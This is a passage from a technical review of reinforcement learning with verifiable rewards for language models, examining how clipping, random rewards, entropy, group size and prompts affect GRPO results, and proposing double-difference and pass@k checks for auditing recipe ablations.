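The asymmetry comes from the upper limit on a token's new probability, which is proportional to its old probability, as the DAPO paper notes. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token at 0.8 can gain 0.16 before the incentive stops, while a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. A push back towards the old policy doesn't obviously favour any kind of response by itself.

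Shao and colleagues give the example of a token with probability 0.85. Its upper clipping limit is above 1, so clipping never pushes the probability down, but it does push it back up if random updates take it below 0.68. For a token with probability 0.02, clipping pushes the probability back down if it rises above 0.024 and back up if it falls below 0.016.

Unlikely tokens have a further disadvantage. If random updates change a token's log-probability by +0.2 or −0.2, its ratio becomes 1.22 or 0.82. Of these, 1.22 is outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.82 is inside it, so clipping corrects only the rise.

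Clipping should therefore make the model do more of what it already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually writes Python code in its solutions, and it is more accurate when it does. But Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its MATH-500 responses and got only 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of the rest. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned OLMo model, wrote code in 98.0% of its responses and got 21% of those right, compared with 40% of the rest. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping reinforces the most common behavior in all these models but helps only when that behavior tends to produce correct answers. This would explain why random rewards didn't help Qwen2.5-7B, although the other rewards did.

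The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A token with probability 0.85 seldom loses a fifth of that probability within a few small updates, so the upward push on it may be rare. Only training runs can show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

### Three ways of removing clipping

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards for 650 steps and removed clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the loss, enlarged the mini-batch to hold all 1,024 rollouts, or collected few enough rollouts at a time to fit in one mini-batch. The last two methods leave a single update per set of rollouts, so clipping never takes effect.

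With clipping, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points and the model wrote code more often. None of the three unclipped versions showed a robust improvement. The model's probabilities for its own tokens also rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it, which is consistent with the derivation.

The team then repeated all four settings with several seeds. Runs with clipping improved consistently, while runs without it showed no meaningful gain on average. Among the runs without clipping, those with adjusted batches stayed within a narrow band, but those with clipping deleted from the loss varied enormously, and some reached high accuracy.

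The narrow band is weak evidence about clipping, because changing the batches also cut the number of updates to an eighth. After 650 steps, those runs had made about as many updates as an ordinary run makes in 81, so they might have stayed flat because the models hadn't changed much. Removing clipping from the loss is a cleaner comparison because it doesn't change the number of updates, but it also gave the most scattered results.

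If the averages of Shao and colleagues are right, a team that compared GRPO with and without clipping on this model could see a difference of about 20 points on MATH-500 even if the reward carried no information.

### Runs that point the other way

Chen and colleagues used the same model, dataset (DeepScaleR), learning rate, clipping limit and group size. In their independent runs, training without clipping often improved accuracy on MATH-500, and training with clipping sometimes lowered it.

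Tightening the clipping limit to 0.1 or 0.15, with six runs at each, mostly made the successful runs more alike. They ended near 70% whatever the limit was, and some runs at each limit failed to improve. If clipping drove the gains, a tighter limit might be expected to strengthen them.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often clipping was active. The share of tokens outside the range never exceeded 0.2% and averaged about 0.1%, which is one token in a response of 1,000. From this they derive a bound that compares the unclipped signal N with the correction C that upper clipping makes to it:

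$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|N|}{\mathbb{E}\,|C|}\;\gtrsim\;17$$

They conclude that the correction is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal.

The bound is less decisive than it looks because it compares the average absolute sizes of the two terms and ignores their direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped signal is large in each update but averages to zero, while the correction can have a consistent direction. The total of random contributions typically grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total of consistent ones grows in proportion to it. If each random contribution had size 17 and each consistent one had size 1, the totals would be about equal after 17² = 289 updates, or about 36 training steps at eight updates per step. The actual correction may be less consistent than this, but the ratio alone can't rule out that it accumulates this way.

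The bound also compares values of the objective, whereas training follows the gradient. If a token with an advantage of +1 has a ratio of 1.21, clipping reduces its contribution to the objective by less than 1%, from 1.21 to 1.20, but removes its contribution to the gradient entirely. The low share of clipped tokens is therefore better evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion than the factor of 17, and the unclipped runs that improved are better evidence than either.

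### What might reconcile the two sets of runs

Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that unclipped training gives scattered results, with some runs reaching high accuracy, so they disagree less about it than their conclusions suggest. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, though it may still make one more likely. The evidence for that comes from the clipped runs, and those results conflict. Shao and colleagues saw consistent gains, while Chen and colleagues saw some declines. The results from Oertell and colleagues are closer to Chen's, since one GRPO seed rose and another fell.

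Several differences in set-up could matter:

- **Prompt.** Chen and colleagues used the default prompt of the training framework verl, which asks for a boxed answer. They write that the prompt of Shao and colleagues left this instruction out, but Shao's appendix lists it in the system prompt. The prompts may therefore differ only in wording or placement. Even that could be important for a model whose starting score varies by almost 20 points between prompts.
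- **Framework.** The same setting can mean different things in different code. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, a batch size of 128 means 128 responses. If the 128 in Chen and colleagues' runs means prompts, each batch holds 2,048 responses, which would make the random steps smaller and change how often clipping is active.
- **Seeds.** With results this scattered, a handful of runs can easily give the wrong impression. If all six clipped runs improved and only three of six unclipped runs did, Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small counts) would give a p-value of 0.18, well short of the usual 0.05.

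Oertell and colleagues changed too much at once for their experiments to settle the matter. Chen and colleagues note that Oertell's team used a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size, a different dataset and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

Finding out whether clipping raises average accuracy would take a few dozen runs in one framework, half with clipping and half without. On current evidence, clipping can affect accuracy under random rewards, but the size of its average effect is unknown and may be close to zero in some set-ups.

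### Clipping and entropy

The evidence that clipping changes the model's behaviour is stronger than the evidence that it changes accuracy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible responses:

$$H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

Entropy is 0.69 when a model splits its probability evenly between two answers and 0.33 when the split is 90 to 10. In Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

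A common first-order estimate says that entropy falls when advantages are higher for likely responses than for unlikely ones. Random advantages have no such link, so the estimate predicts no change. Chen and colleagues show that the missing effect is of second order. For one unclipped update of size η, starting from a policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H]\approx-\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi(\pi)\,\eta^2$$

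where Φ depends on how lopsided the policy is. With two possible responses, Φ is negative when one of them has more than about 82% of the probability, and entropy then rises on average.

Random updates can raise or lower a policy's average entropy, depending on how evenly it splits probability between answers. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers and gives one of them 95% probability. A random step is equally likely to raise or lower that answer's log-odds by one. Raising them moves the probability to 98.1% and reduces entropy by 0.10 nats, while lowering them moves it to 87.5% and increases entropy by 0.18 nats, so entropy rises on average. If the policy starts at 50% for each answer, either step makes the split less even and reduces entropy.

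Chen and colleagues estimated Φ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training questions, with 64 sampled responses per question, and found it was negative for 358 of the questions. This agrees with the rising entropy in their unclipped runs, though the formula describes an idealised update rather than the optimizer used in real training.

Lower entropy did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Training on harder AIME problems with clipping lowered the model's entropy, but accuracy fluctuated and, in one example run, fell. Without clipping, entropy rose on the same problems, and again some runs improved and others declined. In one of these runs, accuracy and entropy rose together. Therefore, even if an ablation shows that a recipe is better at preventing entropy collapse, the recipe may not produce a more accurate model.

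### Raising and lowering entropy without a reward

An entropy term in the loss can be tested without a reward. Wang and colleagues included a term that raises entropy in their one-example recipe, and they also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on that term alone. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4%.

The same model gained about as much from training on a label that never earned a reward as from being rewarded for any readable answer. An ablation that adds an entropy term to a recipe could therefore show a large gain on this model, at least early in training, whether or not the term helps the model learn from rewards.

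Other researchers report gains from the opposite change, lowering entropy. Chen and colleagues' review describes a method by Agarwal and colleagues that minimises the entropy of each token without a verifier, and one by Gao and colleagues that does so with a single unlabelled example. Prabhudesai and colleagues used low entropy as the reward. The size of such gains is uncertain because Chandak and colleagues found that three papers that reward confidence understated their models' scores before training.

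Opposite changes can both help if they correct different faults. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often repeats itself. A model stuck in a loop gives its next token a very high probability, so training it towards less predictable output can break the loop and let it reach an answer. Shao and colleagues tested directly whether discouraging repetition helps, using a reward of 1 for any response in which no string occurs more than ten times. This reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500, but it had little effect on the other models or harmed them.

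Lowering entropy helps a model that finishes its solutions but wavers between answers. Suppose that it gives the right answer 60% of the time and four different wrong answers 10% of the time each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them, which is one way to sharpen a distribution, gives

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+4\times0.1^2}=\frac{0.36}{0.40}=90\%$$

Sharpening does harm when the most likely answer is wrong. If the right answer has a probability of 20%, one wrong answer has 50% and three others have 10% each, the same operation cuts accuracy from 20% to 12.5%. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that lower entropy is less dependable on harder problems.

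A model can have too little variety in one part of a response and too much in another. Average entropy mixes the two, so it is a poor guide to what a recipe has changed. The share of responses that loop, the share with a readable answer and the accuracy of finished responses are more informative. Sampling the untrained model at a lower temperature is also worth trying, since it sharpens the distribution without any training.

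### Group size, learning rate, KL penalty and prompts

Other recipe choices have received less attention. Chen and colleagues reduced the group size from 16 to 8 under random rewards. Most runs still improved, but the runs were less stable and varied more. Mao and colleagues compared groups of four and eight on OLMo-2 and found that large gains were almost equally common with both sizes in their widest sweep.

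The factor (1 − 2^(1−G))/G, which also appears in Mao and colleagues' formula for the covariance of random updates, may explain why smaller groups are noisier. It is about 0.062 for groups of 16 and 0.124 for groups of eight, so halving the group size doubles the variance of the update if the number of prompts stays the same. If the team also doubles the number of prompts, each update uses the same number of rollouts as before and the variance hardly changes. Reports of group-size ablations should therefore state whether the number of prompts or the number of rollouts per update was held fixed.

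In theory, the learning rate has an even stronger effect. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the average change in entropy grows with the square of the step size, so a fifth of the learning rate would give one twenty-fifth of the change per update. This may have contributed to the flat curves that Oertell and colleagues saw with RLOO and REBEL, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO's curve moved considerably in the same study. A clean test would vary only the learning rate.

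The KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, should make training on random rewards less variable by pulling the model back. Both Chen and colleagues and Shao and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so neither study tests this. Shao and colleagues left it out partly because it would have complicated their analysis.

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) presents a theorem that claims steady improvement under GRPO with clipping and a KL penalty but no reward. The theorem sets every advantage to +1, whereas the advantages in an ordinary GRPO group sum to zero, so it describes a different kind of training.

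Clay and colleagues tested the choice of prompts by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 general chat prompts. They ran a similar comparison on OLMo 3. They expected the narrow set to reinforce answers that were already likely and the broad set to make the output more random. They report that random rewards can improve performance within a narrow domain if the model already assigns the right answers a high probability, while training on broad prompts raises entropy and degrades the model's abilities.

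The proposed explanation is that likely responses are sampled more often and so receive more chance rewards. In GRPO they also receive more chance penalties, so the explanation needs something like clipping to keep the two from cancelling. The comparison changed both the number of prompts and their variety. Training on 100 varied prompts, or on 10,000 mathematics problems, would separate these effects. Even so, the result matters for data ablations because a narrow mathematics set could beat a broad one on a mathematics test without any contribution from the reward.

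### Running the test on another choice

The test uses both recipes exactly as the ablation compares them, except that a coin flip replaces the verifier. Both recipes need the precautions for a random-reward control. If a recipe penalizes long responses, its reward is no longer purely random, because the penalty depends on the response. The penalty may still belong in the test, since it gives no direct information about correctness, but any effect could then come from learning to write shorter responses.

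The next step is to check that the recipe choice can affect training. With one update per set of rollouts, changing the clipping limit has no effect. Logging the share of clipped tokens, the entropy and the distance from the reference model will show whether the two recipes behave differently. It also helps catch unintended changes, such as a different number of updates.

Both recipes should use the same seeds, prompts and coin-flip rewards. This removes some noise at the start, though the runs diverge once their first updates differ. The runs also need to be long enough for gains from random rewards to appear.

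The number of runs depends on the difference that matters. If final scores within each recipe have a standard deviation of 10 points, measuring the difference between the recipes to within ±4 points takes

$$n=2\left(\frac{1.96\times10}{4}\right)^2\approx48$$

runs per recipe. Six runs each would give a margin of about ±11 points, enough to detect a 20-point effect of clipping but not the two- or three-point differences that most ablations report. If the scores vary by only two points, two runs each would give the ±4 margin on paper, but several more would be needed to know that the variation is really that small.

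A difference in the averages shows that the choice affects accuracy even when the reward carries no information about correctness. The effect need not come from eliciting a skill the model already has. Chen and colleagues' unclipped run on R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved early, then collapsed because its gradients exploded. A comparison of scores after the collapse would favour clipping because it keeps training stable, which may well help with an informative reward too. Scores and gradient sizes from the middle of training can distinguish a recipe that brings out a skill from one that only avoids a collapse.

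If the averages agree within a narrow margin, the choice has little effect of its own on that model, and any advantage it shows under correct rewards probably depends on the information in those rewards. If they agree only within ±11 points, the test is almost no help in interpreting a three-point difference in an ablation. Comparing the spread of the scores is also useful, because a choice can make a lucky run more likely without changing the average, and an ablation with one run per recipe can't distinguish that effect from a better recipe.

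## Separating elicitation from reward-driven learning in a recipe comparison

A team can train recipes A and B with correct rewards and again with rewards assigned by coin flip. The difference between their scores under coin-flip rewards does not come from information about correctness. Subtracting this difference from the one under correct rewards estimates how much of B's advantage depends on the reward telling right answers from wrong ones.

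### The double difference

Write T for a recipe's accuracy after training with correct, or true, rewards, and R for its accuracy after training with random rewards. The double difference is

$$D=(T_B-T_A)-(R_B-R_A)$$

Both cases in this table are invented. In each of them, B beats A by four points with true rewards.

| Invented case | A, true | B, true | A, random | B, random | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
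| Gap remains under random rewards | 74 | 78 | 66 | 70 | 0 |
| Gap disappears under random rewards | 74 | 78 | 66 | 66 | 4 |

If the gap remains, B scores four points higher even when the reward carries no information, so the team has no reason to think that B learns better from feedback. If the gap disappears, B's advantage appears only when the reward favours correct answers.

The same number can be written as (T_B − R_B) − (T_A − R_A), which is what true rewards add to B beyond random ones, minus what they add to A. In the case where the gap remains, they add eight points to both recipes. A double difference of zero therefore means only that the two recipes gained equally from the reward, and both may have learned from it.

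A positive double difference also doesn't show that B taught the model anything new, because correct rewards may only have selected a skill the model already had.

### How precisely 500 questions can measure it

A score p on n questions has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the four runs are treated as independent, their variances add up. For the case where the gap remains, with 500 questions,

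$$\mathrm{SE}(D)=\sqrt{\frac{0.74\times0.26+0.78\times0.22+0.66\times0.34+0.70\times0.30}{500}}\approx0.040$$

The standard error is 4 points, so the 95% margin is about ±8. The two invented cases differ by only one standard error, so one run of each kind on MATH-500 isn't enough to distinguish them.

Treating the runs as independent wastes information, because all four models answer the same questions. Pairing by question means computing the double difference for each question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then averaging. Suppose that it comes to 0 on 400 questions, +1 on 60 and −1 on 40. The average is 20/500, or 4 points, and its standard error is

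$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2-0.04^2}{500}}\approx0.020$$

Pairing has halved the error to 2 points. The reduction is larger when the four models tend to fail on the same questions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of paired resampling to compare models on competition problems. In that paper, repeated evaluations of one untrained model on 120 problems gave results from about 8.2% to 10.3%, so it helps to average several answers per question.

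Pairing does not reduce the error from differences between training runs. If final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, training noise adds an error of 4 points to the double difference with one seed per setting, 2 points with four seeds and 1 point with sixteen. Combined with a question error of 2 points, the total errors are about 4.5, 2.8 and 2.2 points. Extra seeds also reduce the question error somewhat, which these totals ignore. Detecting even a four-point effect therefore takes something like 64 training runs, with sixteen seeds in each of the four settings, or a larger test set.

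The method is impractical for some models. At the OLMo-2 checkpoint where Mao and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 33 points across random-reward runs, estimating the random-reward gap alone with a standard error of 2 points would take around 545 seeds per recipe.

### Splitting the gain with a majority-vote reward

The double difference relies on T − R, the extra gain from true rewards over random ones. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that this quantity mixes two effects. A model can improve when the reward favours whichever answer is most common among its own rollouts, which requires no answer key. Gao calls this self-consistency elicitation and adds it as a separate training condition. With F for the untrained model's score and S for its score after majority-vote training,

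$$T-F=\underbrace{(R-F)}_{\text{null}}+\underbrace{(S-R)}_{\text{self-consistency}}+\underbrace{(T-S)}_{\text{reward design}}$$

The equation holds for any four numbers, so it can't fail. It also can't show that each term has a single cause.

Shao and colleagues published all the gains needed to apply it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows the result alongside Gao's own figures, which come from a simulator and two small training experiments. "Prior strength" is the probability that the model's most common answer is right.

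| Setting | Null (points) | Self-consistency (points) | Reward design (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, published gains | +21.4 | +5.7 | +2.0 |
| Simulator, prior strength 0.20 | −0.3 | −7.6 | +26.9 |
| Simulator, prior strength 0.35 | −0.2 | −5.3 | +34.8 |
| Simulator, prior strength 0.50 | 0.0 | +7.9 | +20.7 |
| Simulator, prior strength 0.65 | −0.2 | +17.1 | +4.8 |
| Simulator, prior strength 0.80 | −0.2 | +11.6 | +0.7 |
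| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained | 0.0 | +4.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained | −2.0 | −2.0 | +6.0 |

Of the 29.1 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained with true rewards, the null part makes up 74%, self-consistency 20% and reward design 7%. The match to Gao's conditions is approximate because Shao and colleagues fixed their majority labels before training, while Gao takes the majority of each new group. The reward design part, about 2 points, is within sampling error, which is about 2.6 points for two unpaired scores near 77% on 500 questions.

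As expected, a majority vote helps in the simulator when the majority is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong. But random rewards change the simulator's accuracy by at most 0.3 points, while on the real model they account for most of the gain. Gao treats the near-zero result as a sanity check, reasoning that noise should do nothing. However, the simulator describes each problem by one number, so it leaves out the effect that made random rewards puzzling, since it has no answer format for training to correct and no habit of writing code for training to strengthen.

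The paper's "re-audits" of two published results are also simulations. One, labeled Qwen-Math-like, sets the prior strength to 0.80, and the other, labeled OLMo/Llama-like, sets it to 0.35. In the Qwen-like simulation, self-consistency accounts for 98% of the difference between true and random rewards. In the published Qwen figures, it accounts for 5.7 of 7.7 points, or 74%.

Gao made two checks on real models. In one, which involved no training, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 24 school arithmetic problems six times each. A single answer was right 35% of the time. The majority answer was right on 11 problems, and at least one of the six answers was right on 17. These figures show that choosing among answers helps, but they don't measure how training changes a model.

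The other check, in the June 2026 version, did use GRPO, training two models for 80 steps and testing them on 50 problems. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so the claimed change of sign in self-consistency, from +4 to −2, is the difference between gaining two problems and losing one. The Llama model, which Gao says has the weaker prior, started with the higher score, 50% against 44%.

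The majority-vote condition is still a useful addition to a recipe comparison. Take the invented case in which both recipes score 66 with random rewards, and suppose that majority-vote training brings A to 72 and B to 76. The four-point double difference then splits into

$$\big[(76-66)-(72-66)\big]+\big[(78-76)-(74-72)\big]=4+0$$

B's advantage here requires a reward that favours common answers, but not an answer key. Whether this counts as learning from the reward depends on the purpose. When the majority is usually right, a majority vote distinguishes better responses from worse ones, so training on it fits the definition of reward-driven learning. But a team deciding whether to pay for a better verifier would care only about the last term, and for that decision Gao is right that true minus random overstates the benefit.

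Gao also simulated one recipe choice, a filter like DAPO's dynamic sampling. Neither the filter's effect nor its interaction with the type of reward was distinguishable from zero. In DAPO, dynamic sampling added eight points on a real model, which is another reason not to use the simulator to judge recipes.

### Equal gains with different causes

The double difference assumes that true rewards bring out whatever random rewards bring out under the same recipe, and that learning from the reward adds to this. The assumption can fail because the two kinds of training can improve a model by the same amount in different ways. Subtracting the random-reward gain then removes an effect that the true-reward gain never included.

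Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows signs of this. Its use of Python code stays high under spurious rewards, but under true rewards it rises sharply at first and then falls. At step 150 with true rewards, the model scored 78.2% on MATH-500 and used code in 237 of 500 answers, down from 325 before training. With majority-vote rewards, it scored almost as well, 76.4%, and used code in 362 answers. On 160 problems, the model switched from code to plain language after training with true rewards, and its accuracy on them rose from 58.1% to 78.1%.

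Shao and colleagues suggest that the model was learning real knowledge from the true rewards. The counts in their figure make this less certain, because the model was about as accurate in plain language after majority-vote training (83%) as after training with true rewards (82%). However, the majority-vote model used plain language on about half as many problems, and these may have been easier.

The same team got better evidence by changing several rewards so that only responses without Python could earn them. The format reward then stopped improving the model, while rewards based on correct answers still did. This suggests that rewards based on correct answers can raise the score without relying on code, but the format reward apparently can't.

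A double difference of zero can therefore mislead in a recipe comparison. Recipe B might beat A by four points under coin-flip rewards because it strengthens the coding habit faster. Under true rewards, both recipes might drop that habit, and B might win by four points because it makes better use of correct feedback. The double difference would then be zero, even though B has a real advantage in learning from correct feedback.

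Ceilings cause a similar error. Suppose that no recipe can get past 82% on a benchmark, because the remaining problems are too hard or have wrong labels, and that true rewards move each recipe halfway from its random-reward score to that limit. A would go from 66 to 74 and B from 70 to 76. The double difference would be −2, as if B had learned less from the reward, although both closed half the distance. A harder benchmark reduces this problem.

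Three checks help detect whether B's advantage over A has different causes under true and random rewards. The first compares how often answers contain code, a readable result or endless repetition, to see whether both rewards changed the same habits. The second compares the questions on which B beats A under each reward. The third blocks a suspected habit in both recipes, as the ban on Python does, to see whether the gap survives. None of these checks proves a common cause, but a gap that involves the same habits and the same questions under both rewards is much more likely to be elicitation.

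### What pass@k adds

A comparison at large sampling budgets gives a different kind of evidence. If pᵢ is the probability that the model solves problem i in one attempt, then on a benchmark of N problems

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

A problem the model solves 2% of the time adds almost nothing to pass@1, but at k = 256 the chance of at least one success is 99.4%. Comparing pass@k before and after training therefore helps separate problems the model has become able to solve from problems it could already solve occasionally.

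The pass@k curves of the base and trained models can cross. For example, a base model might solve one of a benchmark's two problems 30% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises from 20% to 45%, while pass@32 falls from 98% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models with RLVR-trained versions on six benchmarks. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model was ahead by about nine points at k = 128. The model trained with the DAPO recipe, among the strongest on AIME 2024, also lost its lead at small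 k on that benchmark as k increased.

The team concluded that RLVR makes a model find correct answers more efficiently but does not give it reasoning that the base model lacks. They found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's outputs, can extend what the model can solve.

At large k, a model can get problems right by lucky guessing. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one on about 23% of problems. Base models get more of these lucky hits because their wrong answers are more varied. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. The base models weren't merely guessing,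 but the AIME sample is too small to show how much guessing contributed to the crossover there.

In a comparison that bears directly on recipe ablations, they trained models with six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO, and measured how far each model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. The shortfall was large for all six and varied little between them. If the base model's pass@256 is a fair target, the choice of algorithm mattered much less than the base model ability that all six left unused.

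*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical account that treats training as a shift of probability between solution strategies shared by many problems. The paper proves that when different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the chance of success on some problem. The curves cross when this drop reaches the hardest problems. The theorem depends on this model of training, in which the strategies themselves never improve.

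Pass@k and the random-reward control measure different things. Making a rare method reliable may require a correct reward, and the double difference is then positive even though pass@256 doesn't change. If recipe B leads A at k = 1 but not at k = 64, B has probably made solutions more reliable on problems that both models can solve. If the lead persists at large k, B's model solves more problems than A's, or at least has lost fewer of the problems it could solve before training.

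### Evidence for new capability

The strongest case for new capability comes from invented tasks, where the base model has little to recall. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) invented four algebraic systems (this is a different group from the one behind one-example training). In one system, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and each number is a count of steps forward or back. Three steps forward, written FWD (ad), followed by 33 steps back, BACK (ef), gives 30 steps back, BACK (ec).

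The team trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Training made 22.6% of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts solvable, which the team defined as an average success rate of at least one in eight. The mean success rate on these problems was 60%. Pass@k rose over the whole range of k, unlike in the experiments of Yue and colleagues.

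The explanation is that errors multiply. If a model gets each step right with probability p and the steps are independent, it solves a five-step problem with probability p⁵. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.7 changes that from

$$0.3^5\approx0.0024\quad\text{to}\quad0.7^5\approx0.168$$

The measured results fit reasonably well. Success on whole problems correlated with the product of the step accuracies at between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had already mastered.

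This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model useful on problems where it had been useless. It is less clear that the model gained a new ability, because the base model could already do the single steps some of the time. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. The 22.6% might well shrink if the base models had more attempts.

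*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a condition for learning of this kind when the verifier checks only the final answer. Training raises or lowers the probability of choosing an operation at a given step according to the ratio between the chance of a correct final answer if the model chooses it and the chance if it doesn't. With a coin-flip reward, the corresponding ratio is 1 for every choice, so the reward favours none of them. An experiment like the one with invented algebra would therefore be a good test for comparing recipes, because there is little to elicit from the base model and the reward has to guide the learning.

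Zhang and colleagues looked for the few token choices that account for the gain from reinforcement learning in competition mathematics. GRPO training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then had the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's token only where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

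Simpler changes to the base model recovered much less of the gain. Starting every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. Sharpening the base model's own distribution recovered about 18% on MATH-500 and gave no consistent gain on AIME. Forcing the word "Wait" at fixed places cut accuracy to 4.5%. If training only made the base model's most likely answers even more likely, sharpening should have recovered more of the gain. At least on AIME, the trained model had learned which token to choose at particular points.

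The mixed model also complicates the argument from pass@k. The table gives the percentage of the 120 problems solved within k attempts in a separate, larger run.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained with GRPO | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Base with about 4% of tokens replaced | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

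The base and trained models tie at 256 attempts, but the base model solves more problems when it borrows some of the trained model's choices. With this borrowing, it leads the trained model by 6.1 points at k = 256 (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the unaided base model by 5.9 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues say that these results don't establish that there are reasoning paths unavailable to the base model. The results do show that a tie in pass@k isn't enough to conclude that training added nothing to the set of solvable problems, because the model may have learned something useful while a loss of variety cancelled the benefit.

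Memorization is less of a concern here than on older benchmarks. The gain was largest on AIME 2025, from 9.8% to 22.9%, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that Qwen3 base models could complete that year's problems from memory.

### Elicitation as a matter of degree

A language model gives some probability to almost every sequence of tokens, including a correct proof of any provable theorem that fits in its output, so in a strict sense training never creates an ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a more practical test based on a model's accessible support, which is the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more likely, while creation enlarges the set.

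Their analysis shows how large a gain elicitation can produce. When training maximizes reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model p₀, the best possible policy q is

$$q(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose correct answers to a question start with a total probability of 0.1% and earn a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. With a penalty strength of β = 0.2, the best policy raises the probability of a correct answer to 13%, and with β = 0.1 it raises it to 96%. Only the penalty strength differs between the two cases. If we measured only pass@1, the increase to 96% would look like a new ability.

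Li and Liu use "creation" mainly for behaviour that ordinary sampling can't reach because it requires a long series of unlikely steps. Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps can bring it within reach. The algebra experiment is a borderline case, because training on single operations made each step more likely until whole chains became common. The result looks like creation with a budget of 128 attempts but may look like elicitation with a few thousand.

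Mao and colleagues define reachability as the highest expected accuracy that any permitted training procedure can attain from a given checkpoint within a fixed training budget. The permitted procedures can include or exclude correct rewards, so the same checkpoint has one reachability value with feedback about correctness and another without it. A claim that recipe B gives a model a new ability must likewise come with details of how many times the base model tried and failed, what prompt it received, and whether it still fails with ten times as many attempts.

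## Auditing published recipe ablations

A recipe study can report that one recipe gives a higher final test score, reaches the same score in fewer steps, produces shorter answers or keeps training from collapsing. The elicitation argument mainly threatens conclusions about test scores. If a recipe halves the number of training steps on a given model, that result holds whether the model was learning from the reward or bringing out a skill it already had.

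Four studies show how much this distinction matters. *DAPO* adds five techniques to plain GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) removes two terms from GRPO's loss and, in a separate experiment, compares prompt templates and training questions. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) reruns popular techniques in a single software framework because earlier papers had recommended opposite choices. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) pre-trains a small model from scratch and compares data mixtures on it.

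| Study | Choices compared | Base models | Tests, and their age relative to the models | Seeds | Reported effects | Random-reward or one-example runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Five techniques, added in turn | Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024; older | Not stated | 1 to 8 points per technique, 20 in total | None |
| Liu and colleagues, loss | GRPO with and without two divisions | Qwen2.5-1.5B; Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematics pre-training | Five sets, including AIME 2024 and MATH-500; all older | Not stated in the main text | Similar accuracy, much shorter wrong answers | None in the main text |
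| Liu and colleagues, data | Three templates, four question sets | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | The same five sets; all older | Not stated in the main text | About 40% with any template; the best question set varies | None in the main text |
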